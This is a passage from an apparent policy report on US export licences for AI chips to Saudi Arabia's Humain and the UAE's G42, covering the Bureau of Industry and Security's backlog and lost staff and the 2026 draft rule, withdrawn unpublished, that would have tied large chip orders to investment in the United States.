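On 19 November, hours before the authorisation, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over the next three years. Commerce authorised 35,000 chips, which is 5.8 percent of that number but 94 percent more than the 18,000 chips of the first phase announced in May. Critics and defenders of the licensing system can therefore describe the same authorisation as restrictive or generous, depending on which announcement they compare it with.

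Comparing the authorisation with 600,000 chips is fair because Humain itself published that figure, on the same day, as a measure of what it meant to build. But the November total included chips for data centres in the United States, which need no export licence, whereas the May plan had been for Saudi Arabia alone, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* pointed out. Humain did not say how it would divide the total, but if half the chips were for American sites, the authorisation would cover 12 percent of the Saudi half. The comparison also sets a first licence against three years of planned purchases.

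The figure of 600,000 GPUs was also hard to reconcile with Humain's own building plans. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, they would need 1.7 gigawatts by late 2028. In August, Humain had planned to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, and it had promised parts of its future capacity to AMD and other chip suppliers. Humain could house all the GPUs only if the American sites took a large share of them or if it built much faster than it had planned three months earlier. The announced figure was "up to" 600,000, however, so Humain could also buy far fewer.

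The 18,000 figure is in some ways a better comparison, because it refers to a defined first phase for the same company, country and product. HUMAIN described the cluster as about 18,000 "GB300 GPUs", so it was counting single GPUs rather than two-GPU modules. If Commerce counted the same way, the authorisation covered the whole first phase, with about 17,000 chips left over.

That comparison leaves out how much Humain had promised to other companies since May. By November it had assigned the 18,000 chips to its first cluster with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which left 17,000 for everything else. The authorisation was for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so AMD chips might also count towards it. The comparison also omits the six months between Nvidia's announcement of the first phase and permission to buy it.

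### What has arrived and what is running

On 29 December 2025, 40 days after the authorisation, Amin wrote on LinkedIn that Humain's first shipment of Nvidia chips had arrived. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) quotes him as saying that staff would have everything "up and running before the start of the new year". He did not say how many chips there were, but the shipment was probably small, because installing tens of thousands would take more than three days.

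The UAE's ambassador did not report a first batch under the same authorisation until 170 days after it was granted. Humain and G42 both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Humain's delivery shows that a buyer could meet them in less than six weeks, at least for a small shipment, so the requirements alone are unlikely to explain the longer Emirati wait, unless G42's were much stricter.

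Humain opened its Nvidia cloud service to customers around 1 September 2026. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports that the Saudi Ministry of Commerce was using it for inspections and fraud detection, and that customers had taken more than 90 percent of the capacity. The service runs on HGX B300 servers, which use the same generation of GPU as the GB300 but pair it with ordinary processors. Humain did not say how many it had, but it planned to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, enough for roughly 12,000 GPUs.

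High use of a small cluster is weak evidence of demand for hundreds of thousands of chips. Two months earlier, Just Security had reported signs of slackening demand in the region and wrote that Humain executives had given few specifics about their building plans on a Saudi podcast in May. High use and slackening demand are compatible, since a government can fill a first cluster with its ministries' work and still have few other customers for the next one.

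On 31 August AMD, Humain and the network company Cisco said that a cluster of AMD's MI355X GPUs was also serving customers, and Amin said that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Largest AMD inference cluster*. AMD had promised large-scale capacity by early 2026, so the project was some months late. The MI355X is powerful enough to need a licence for Saudi Arabia, so either the November authorisation covered these chips or Commerce issued a separate, unannounced licence. The partners planned to add up to 250 megawatts from the second half of 2027.

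The Qualcomm project has barely started. The law firm Covington (2025), which advised Qualcomm, announced in October 2025 that Humain was aiming for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026. By February 2026 Humain had installed 1,024 of an older chip, the AI 100. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* reported that the AI200 would not be available until the end of 2026 and the AI250 until 2027, so an export licence could not have made them arrive sooner.

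Groq, an American maker of chips for running trained AI models, was already supplying computing for Humain's chatbot in August 2025, and the two companies planned to expand in 2026. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (September 2026) describes Humain's working systems and mentions Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, but not Groq or the xAI site.

Humain's project with xAI is one of the largest it has announced. In November 2025, the companies said they would build a network of Saudi data centres around a main site of more than 500 megawatts. A year later, Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, still described it as a future project. At full size, it would need about 175,000 GPUs, five times the number Commerce had authorised for Humain.

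Amazon's plans are a useful test because an American cloud company should get a licence more easily than Humain. In November 2025 Humain said that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. In September 2026 the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) put the zone's capacity at up to 50 megawatts by 2028, shared between Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips. That would fit about 17,500 GPUs, or 12 percent of the original number. AWS may add more later, but no published licensing decision explains why the zone would start so small.

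| Nvidia-based plan in Saudi Arabia | Announced | Size | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh and Dammam, first phase | August 2025 | Up to 200 MW | 70,000 |
| xAI main site | November 2025 | More than 500 MW | 175,000 |
| AWS AI Zone | November 2025 | Up to 150,000 GPUs | 150,000 |
| AWS AI Zone, capacity by 2028 | September 2026 | Up to 50 MW | 17,500 |
| Humain's cloud by mid-2027 | September 2026 | About 35 MW | 12,000 |
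| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | October 2026 | Up to 84 MW | 27,000 (Humain's figure) |

Humain's plans became much smaller as it set dates for them. Its October 2026 expansion is the most detailed so far. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the company would install Blackwell Ultra chips from the end of 2026 and Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that, of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer. The other 34 may be the same capacity as the 35 megawatts planned for Humain's cloud, since the figures are so close.

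Eleven months after announcing 600,000 GPUs, Humain had a schedule for about 27,000, fewer than its first authorisation allowed. It may never have had customers, money or buildings for the larger number, or it may have planned around the licences it thought it could get. The shrinking of the AWS project supports the first explanation, since Humain's licence did not limit Amazon. So does the slow growth of the cloud, which would use only about a third of the authorised chips by mid-2027.

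Electricity is probably one of the constraints. On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million will pay for GPUs with a load of about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. The loans show that Humain was still financing the electricity supply that its 2025 announcements had assumed. The gap between 25 megawatts and 1 gigawatt does not prove a shortage, because developers have to build grid connections years ahead.

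New sites will also take time. At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun work on 100 megawatts of capacity that should open in 2028. According to Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 marks progress for Saudi Arabia’s AI infrastructure* (2026), DataVolt had already announced the campus in 2025, before construction began.

### Saudi Arabia's licence position

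Saudi Arabia remains in country group D:4, and exporters still need a licence to send it advanced AI chips. This requirement also covers chips that AWS or xAI would own there. The July 2026 rule that gave named Emirati recipients access without individual licences did not extend to Humain. Commerce has announced no authorisation for Humain beyond the 35,000 chips, but it does not normally publish licences, so there may be others.

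Humain will probably need another authorisation soon. Its planned 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and 13,000 AMD GPUs total 40,000, which would exceed the 35,000 limit if Commerce counts both makers' chips one for one. Hawkins described the limit as a quantity of computing power, so each Vera Rubin chip might also use up more of it than a GB300.

Just Security's analysts expect Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubt that Washington can keep favouring one country over the other. Politics in Washington may delay equal treatment. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 gave members of Congress a new argument for several bills to tighten chip controls. Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain would survive because they are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expected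 Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to look more closely at who uses the chips and make "fewer splashy announcements".

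## The licensing office: backlog, lost staff and decisions at the top

In 2025 BIS was slow to process license applications from many kinds of exporters, including companies that had nothing to do with AI or the Middle East, so part of the Gulf delay may have come from the licensing office itself. Applications had begun to pile up there three months before Trump's trip to Abu Dhabi.

### The hold of February 2025 and the summer backlog

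Around 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office, BIS stopped work on many licence applications. It did not announce the hold, and exporters learned of it from licensing staff. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* cites nine lawyers and advisers who said that BIS employees blamed a policy review and did not know when the pause would end. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, told its members that there was no "formal hold". It said that James Rockas, the acting head of BIS, had asked to check that licences fitted the new administration's policy, and that licensing officers had put some applications on hold in the meantime.

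*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by TTNews, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officers had instructions to suspend all processing and that the pause lasted months. Photographs of one officer's written procedures supported this account.

By 1 August 2025 thousands of export applications were stalled, according to two sources in MarineLink's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story. One US official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. Reuters did not give an exact count, so the comparison rests on that one anonymous official, but exporters' complaints make it believable. A trade consultant told Reuters about delays for radar and sonar going to Latin America. Export Compliance Daily's *US export licensing has almost become stagnant,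 former official says* (2025) reports that Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative, blamed the slowdown on staff cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team.

"Thousands" of pending applications would be normal even in a good year. BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, or about 104 a day, and took an average of 38 days on each. At that rate, about 4,000 applications would be pending on a typical day.

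According to the Bloomberg investigation, the number of applications fell by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025, but the number that BIS processed fell by about 25 percent. BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025, which implies about 40,700 the year before. If it had kept up with new applications in 2024, its backlog would have grown by about 4,000 applications in 2025. This estimate is rough because both percentages come from anonymous sources.

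### How many people left

Bloomberg reported that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 percent of its staff, based on data from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit published in June, supports the percentage. It counted 585 funded posts at the end of fiscal 2024, of which 52 were vacant. That left 533 employees, and 101 is 19 percent of 533. The 101 is a net fall in headcount, so more than 101 people may have left if BIS hired any replacements.

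The figure covers all of BIS, and many of those who left had never handled export licences. One of Bloomberg's sources said that about half of a group of roughly 85 people who dealt with import restrictions had left. Using LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews, Bloomberg's reporters counted departures from the licensing unit, Export Administration, and found that nearly a fifth of its 218 employees had left. Some of their sources said these included at least 15 licensing officers. This count can miss people without public profiles, and it does not subtract new hires.

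The unit also lost much of its experience. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing was among those who left. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of the departing staff were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

The office had little spare capacity even before staff left. GAO found that the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, while Export Administration grew only from 217 posts to 218. Applications per post therefore rose from 114 to 174. BIS then processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, a fall about as large as the unit's loss of staff. This is some evidence that the departures reduced output, though the hold and a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 reduced it too.

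BIS was also short of money at first. In spring 2025 the White House budget office was blocking $20 million, or 12 percent of BIS's budget, according to a congressional letter described by Gibson Dunn (2025). Congress later increased the budget, but mostly for enforcement. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would likewise add 370 enforcement posts but only 38 in Export Administration (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Those 38 would roughly replace the people the unit had lost, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who has led BIS since March 2025, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that their work would support enforcement.

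The office's workload is likely to grow. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that report their shipments.

### Kessler's review and Lutnick's final word

BIS's leaders also became more involved in individual decisions. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence and had a computer system for doing so. Earlier under secretaries had rarely looked at individual applications, and the regulations give the post no defined role in them except deciding appeals. When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved.

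According to the same investigation, Lutnick often demanded the final word and had delayed both chip licences and staff travel. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false. The person agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

Extra review can slow even an application that nobody opposes. A summary of a reform bill, Congress Docket's *H.R. 8289*, names the stages an application passes through, and Kessler's and Lutnick's checks probably come near the end:

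1. BIS receives the application and assigns it to a licensing officer. Exporters have reported long waits at this stage, and when an officer leaves, somebody else has to take over the pending cases.
2. The officer refers it to other departments. Their staff may not have the information they need, because BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers in a separate classified system. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to get more information through the dispute process. An application can therefore enter a formal dispute even though no department wants to stop it.
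3. The officer signs off on the licence, and a second official countersigns.
4. The licence waits for Kessler's check. BIS processes about 122 applications per working day, so spending two minutes on each would take him four hours a day.
5. If Lutnick also wants to decide, the licence waits until he has time, and he has to fit it around tariffs and trade negotiations.

A small shortfall in step 4 would soon create a long queue. If Kessler cleared 100 applications a day while 122 arrived, 1,100 would be waiting after 50 working days, and a new one would wait 11 working days for his review. But he probably lets many routine licences through without reading them, since Bloomberg's sources said only that he wanted the ability to review them.

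The legal deadlines do little to prevent such waits. Although BIS can treat another department's silence as consent, exporters still need an answer from Kessler. BIS also leaves some applications open far beyond the ninety-day limit. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, in which 31 percent had applications that had been pending for one to two years.

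### What the processing times show

Most of the increase in BIS's average processing time came before the hold or the staff losses. Critics usually compare the 2025 average of 62 days with the fiscal 2023 average of 38. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, when Biden was president. In February 2026 Kessler told a staff meeting that the statistics showed no change in licensing, and some of those present reportedly groaned. Judged by the average alone, he was nearly right, since it rose by only two days from 2024 to 2025.

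But the average covers only the applications that BIS finished. An application that has waited a year isn't counted until someone decides it, so a growing backlog can leave the average almost unchanged. The average also combines routine cases with difficult ones. If 90 percent of applications took 40 days and the rest took 260, the average would still be 62 days.

*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a CSIS survey of 31 technology exporters conducted between January and March 2026, found much longer waits. Of the exporters surveyed, 56 percent reported an average wait of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported an average within the ninety-day limit. The researchers found the companies through trade associations that wanted faster licensing, and warned that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Exports to China explain part of the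 result, since the median wait was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others, although there were only seven companies in the second group.

SIA members reported an average wait of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg. The person familiar with BIS's operations replied that chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average covers an unusually difficult group of cases.

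BIS does not publish processing times by destination or product. H.R. 8289, which Democrat Gregory Meeks and Republican Darrell Issa introduced in the House, would require it to give Congress those figures every quarter, including medians. The bill would also direct BIS to decide within ninety days and order an audit of its review process, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The figures would show whether applications to export AI chips to Saudi Arabia take longer than others.

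### "Rubber-stamping" and the Warren letter

The department's main defence is that the old system was too lax. Kessler testified in July 2026 that before Trump returned, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been "rubber-stamping" licences even for sensitive technology. His best evidence is the bureau's report that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, mostly Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 such licences.

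That is a change in policy, but it does not explain why other applicants waited. Neither G42 nor Humain was on the Entity List. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, so approval was not automatic before 2025 either. A stricter office can also still refuse applications quickly, whereas the companies in both surveys complained about long waits and said they could not find out what was happening. Some told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to get updates that BIS used to give routinely.

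Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, collected many of these criticisms in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler dated 29 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that BIS had slowed its licensing "to a trickle" and had processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than its 2019 to 2023 average. She asked them to say by 12 August whether Kessler was personally reviewing applications, whether the loss of staff explained the delays, and whether the committees that settle disputes between departments still met regularly.

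"Trickle" is an exaggeration for an office that processed 30,500 applications in a year. Warren also compared 62 days with 38 but left out the 60-day average for 2024, which appears in an annual report she cited. Her question about the committees may be the most important, because disputed applications could wait indefinitely if the committees stopped meeting, no matter how many licensing officers BIS had.

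### How much of the Gulf delay this explains

The waits for Gulf approvals look less unusual when compared with the waits other exporters face. The Gulf application dates are not public, so the waits in the table start from public events.

| Wait | Days |
|---|---|
| BIS average, fiscal 2023 | 38 |
| BIS average, 2024 | 60 |
| BIS average, 2025 | 62 |
| SIA members' exports to allies, first half of 2025 | 76 |
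| Humain, from the August "formalities" remark to authorisation | 86 |
| Microsoft, from the Abu Dhabi signing to its licences | 109 to 138 |
| Exporters without China as a main market, median in the CSIS survey | 135 |
| G42, from the signing to authorisation | 188 |
| Exporters with China as a main market, median in the CSIS survey | 210 |

Microsoft waited about as long as an ordinary technology exporter. Humain's 86-day wait included the whole government shutdown, which lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and slowed licence reviews across several departments. The shutdown may also help explain why G42 received no authorisation in October but got one a week after the government reopened.

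But the Gulf applications had unusual political support. The president had announced the partnerships, Lutnick had signed the UAE agreement, and the White House AI adviser was pressing for speed. One law firm had heard that BIS might let urgent applications through even during the February hold. A few large applications with this much support did not have to wait behind thousands of others, so the general backlog probably added weeks rather than months to the Gulf delay. The negotiations over security and investment more easily explain the rest.

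Nvidia's H20 chip for China shows that an exporter can have political approval and still be waiting for a licence. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and Lutnick confirmed sales would go ahead. Reuters reported on 1 August that BIS had not issued any.

High-level attention also meant that the Gulf licences depended on Lutnick, who might not act even with the president's support. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported for Axios that Trump had approved action on chip sales three times while Lutnick stalled it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the planned action was against companies suspected of diverting chips. Lutnick was reportedly delaying a restriction there, whereas he had delayed an export in the UAE case, so a general preference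 for strict controls does not explain both delays.

The loss of experts may have affected the Gulf cases more than the backlog did. BIS helped negotiate both agreements, and someone had to turn the security promises into conditions that inspectors could check. Losing the director of semiconductor licensing must have made that harder, but Humain still received its first chips within six weeks of authorisation.

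The limit of 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain was a policy choice, not a result of the staff shortage. An application for 100,000 chips need not take much longer to process than one for 35,000. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), including 75,000 each for several Chinese companies. Those chips were less powerful than the GB300, and the records listed them as not yet shipped, but the approvals show that BIS could authorise large quantities with a reduced staff.

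## The withdrawn 2026 proposal to tie large chip orders to US investment

In early March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring US permission for AI chip exports to almost every country. The rule might also have required the largest buyers to invest in the United States, as the UAE had agreed to do. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from leaks.

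The department had been promising a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* gives the planned title as "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide". The draft that other agencies received in late February was 129 pages long and was the sixth version from BIS, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Capacity's *Washington* (2026) reported that the draft would have extended a licence requirement from about 40 countries to nearly all countries.

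Commerce confirmed on 5 March that it was considering new rules. It said it had advanced exports through its "historic Middle East agreements" and that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". Officials therefore saw the Gulf deals as a possible model for other countries, less than four months after authorising the first chips for G42 and Humain.

### The size bands

The conditions grew stricter as the number of chips increased. Alper and Nellis of Reuters described four bands, based on a document the agency had seen. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives a somewhat different version, measured in GB300 GPUs.

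| Chips | Alper and Nellis | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents clustering | Faster approval |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | Clearance before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities and possible inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export officials as well | The same |
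| 200,000 or more | Investment in US data centres or security guarantees | Investment in US AI infrastructure and national security assurances |

Even for sales to the smallest buyers, Nvidia or AMD would have had to monitor the chips afterwards, and the buyer would have had to use software that stopped the chips from joining a larger cluster. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A buyer could have used 1,000 isolated chips to run finished models for customers, but could not have combined several exempt orders into one large training system.

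The software condition addressed a weakness in the Diffusion Rule, which let each company in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a buyer could import far more by setting up shell companies, and suggested cutting the allowance to about 300. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 1,000 GB300s are equivalent to 2,500 to 3,800 H100s, so Commerce was considering a larger allowance than Biden's and relying on software and monitoring to prevent abuse.

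The accounts differ most over the top band. Alper and Nellis wrote for Reuters that Commerce might require investment or security guarantees, which could have let a country qualify without investing. Tom's Hardware and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis based on the press reports, described both as requirements. The Reuters account is better evidence because it was based on a document, though the text could still have changed.

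The top band would have affected few projects. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, 200,000 chips need about 570 megawatts. Even Humain's planned main site with xAI, at an estimated 175,000 chips, would probably have fallen just below that limit.

### What two buyers would have owed

An order for 35,000 GB300s, the number Commerce authorised for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025, would have fallen in the band up to 100,000. This is true whether "GB300" means one GPU or a module of two, because the total would be at most 70,000 GPUs. The buyer's government would have had to give Washington assurances and, according to Tom's Hardware, the buyer would also have needed clearance before applying for a licence. Inspectors might have visited the site.

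These bands would not have required the buyer to invest. But the UAE had to present investment plans before Commerce approved even a first batch of chips for American companies. On paper, the proposal was therefore less demanding for an order of this size than the deal it was supposed to formalise. Saudi Arabia had already provided the kind of government assurances that the band required, according to the document Reuters saw.

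An order for 500,000 chips would have been well inside the top band. It would have needed a licence, and accounts differ on whether it would also have required investment in the United States, security guarantees or both. None of the reports includes the amount of investment the government would have demanded. At the estimated price of $53,000 per GPU, a buyer required to match the full order dollar for dollar would have had to invest $26.5 billion. Matching only the chips above 200,000 would have required $15.9 billion. If the government had instead required equal capacity in the United States, the buyer would have had to build about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres there.

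If matching covered the whole purchase, the 200,000-chip threshold would also have given companies a strong reason to order just under it or to split a purchase between several buyers. A buyer of 199,999 chips would have owed no investment, while a buyer of 200,000 would have owed $10.6 billion.

How the proposal would have treated a split order depends on what the officials meant to count. Tom's Hardware describes the top band as covering chips operated by one entity in one country, whereas Alper and Nellis refer at different points to exports, firms and installations. For example, G42's share of the reported UAE ceiling of 500,000 chips a year was 100,000, which would have put it in the second band. If three American companies had divided the other 400,000 equally, each would have received about 133,000. The UAE could then have imported 500,000 chips in a year without any single buyer reaching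 the investment band.

The proposal's effect on South Korea would have depended on whether its limits applied to each country or to each buyer. NVIDIA (2025) announced that the Korean government and several companies would install more than 260,000 of its GPUs, with just over 50,000 going to government-backed projects and a similar number to Samsung. Korea would have been in the top band under a limit for each country, but the government-backed projects and Samsung would have needed only government assurances if each buyer were counted separately. Buyers would also have needed to know whether the count restarted each year, because without a restart G42 would have reached 200,000 chips after two years at its reported annual allocation.

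### Diversion, large clusters and predictable terms

A worldwide licence requirement would have made it harder for smugglers to avoid controls by moving to another country. The Carnegie Endowment reported that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 restrictions on the Middle East and Central Asia. If Washington had added only the new smuggling centres to the list of restricted countries, smugglers could have moved again. Under a worldwide requirement, BIS would have had an application naming the buyer and the intended use wherever the chips were going.

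Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. The monitoring and anti-clustering software required in the lowest band would have addressed diversion, since a smuggler might buy a few hundred chips through a shell company. Site visits and government guarantees suited a cluster of 200,000 chips, where the greater concern is who trains models on it and how well the owner protects those models.

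The investment condition would have added little to either kind of protection, though it could have helped keep computing capacity in the United States. Alper and Nellis reported that the investment was to be in AI data centres, which suited that goal better than the version of the UAE deal in which any investment in the United States might have qualified.

Published bands could also have made planning easier. In the summer of 2025, an Emirati buyer could not find out from any public document when the investment was due or what would satisfy Lutnick. Under the proposal, a company ordering 35,000 chips could at least have seen that its order was well below the investment threshold.

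But officials would still have had much to decide. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, reported that the licensing office would have reviewed exports case by case, considering government agreements and how much computing power each user wanted. The rule would have made the process more predictable. A buyer in the top band would have known that US officials might ask for investment, but not how much would be enough.

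### The cost to allies

Many of the countries the rule would have covered were close American allies whose companies could already buy chips without a licence. Khan called the requirements "overly broad" and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies, not security. An industry source quoted by Axios called the draft "diffusion 2.0", although Biden's rule had largely exempted 18 allies and not required anyone to invest in the United States.

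Dollar-for-dollar matching would double the capital a foreign buyer had to raise, but the buyer would own the investment it made. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the cost when it argued that matching would make chips twice as expensive for foreign companies. The lasting cost would depend on how well the American investment performed. If it earned three percentage points a year less than the buyer could have earned elsewhere, the condition would add about 15 percent to the price of the chips over five years.

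Many companies would still have struggled to raise the capital. G42 and Humain have close ties to sovereign funds, but a private data-centre company in Europe cannot commit its government's money. Fudan University's analysis gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s, the threshold for the top band. Depending on how Commerce counted chips spread over several countries, Nscale might have needed to find billions of dollars of extra investment for a project serving an American customer.

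The Fudan analysis also objected to inspections and disclosure. A cloud company might have to identify its customers to keep its chips, and could lose their trust by doing so. A Chinese university has little reason to favour American controls, but foreign companies could reasonably worry about giving the US government confidential information that might help their American competitors. Capacity reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would also have needed licences for their own foreign data centres, so the rule would have burdened those competitors too.

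BIS would also have had to process the new applications. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2025 that using chips as leverage everywhere would leave the government with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. It noted that Biden officials had spent months helping to broker the deal between Microsoft and G42 without reaching a wider agreement with the UAE. By March 2026, BIS's licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its staff. The small-order exemption would have reduced the extra work, but each larger buyer would have needed an assurance from its government, which BIS could not have obtained quickly.

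Allies could also retaliate. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Carnegie Endowment feared that both countries might cooperate less if Washington restricted their own chip purchases. Allies could also buy chips elsewhere. A rapid switch to Chinese suppliers was unlikely because Huawei had few chips to offer the Gulf in 2025. But a country planning its data centres for the 2030s might still try to reduce its dependence on American approval.

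Six weeks after the withdrawal, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and urged like-minded countries to diversify their digital infrastructure. But it objected partly to the constant changes, and a permanent rule might have given allies more certainty than another abandoned plan, even if they disliked the terms.

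### Withdrawal after fifteen days

Commerce sent the draft on 26 February to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that coordinates agencies' reviews of new regulations. The office's website listed it as withdrawn on 13 March. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* that the notice included no explanation and that people familiar with the draft had found it "quite burdensome".

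Officials played down the proposal's importance. On 5 March, one official told Axios that it was a "very, very early set of ideas", and a White House official said it did not reflect the president's position on export controls. After the withdrawal, another official told Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft", according to a later version of Freifeld's story.

The proposal was a draft, since Commerce had not published it, but it is hard to believe that it was "very early" when it was the sixth version and had reached formal review. Axios reported that a rule needs Lutnick's signature to leave the department. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted that Commerce had submitted the text as a final rule, the form an agency uses for a regulation it intends to put into force. The reported terms were therefore serious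 proposals from Commerce, although the White House had not accepted them.

A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine security with American dominance in AI. The White House official's complaint about a lack of encouragement for exports supports this. Neither said the investment condition was the reason. Agencies might have objected to licensing exports to close allies, to inspecting foreign data centres, or to the work involved.

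BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* points out that the withdrawal did not change anyone's legal obligations. The 200,000-chip threshold never took effect, and existing licences remained valid. Three days after the withdrawal, Commerce opened a new phase of its American AI Exports Program, inviting groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, models, software and security for foreign buyers. Fudan University treats the program as a separate initiative, but it fitted the White House's preference for promoting exports much better than the draft rule did.

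### From private bargains to a published rule

The Gulf deals were hard to copy because buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed US licences, which Washington could withhold, while companies in South Korea and Britain did not. To bargain with allies in the same way, the Commerce Department first had to create a new restriction, and the allies could see it doing so.

Officials writing a rule also have to settle questions that they can leave open in a single deal. Lutnick could judge whether one set of Emirati investment plans was good enough, but a regulation for every country has to define who counts as the buyer, what period applies and who must invest, or leave those decisions to the licensing office. Once the government publishes a threshold, buyers below it can cite the rule when officials ask them for more. Commerce had obtained investment plans from the UAE for far fewer than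 200,000 chips, so strictly following the leaked bands would have reduced its leverage.

Such a rule may still be possible, even though one draft failed. The administration might have agreed on a version that exempted allies or used only security conditions. It is also unclear whether published bands would have led to faster approvals, because BIS never processed an application under them.

The rule that BIS published in November 2026 was narrower. Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes neither an investment condition nor bands for order size. Its main new threshold requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is the computing power of 200 to 300 GB300s, so the rule can apply to a fairly small data centre with Chinese customers. A Korean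 company buying 200,000 chips for its own use still needs no American licence.

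## The Abu Dhabi campus: construction, power and war

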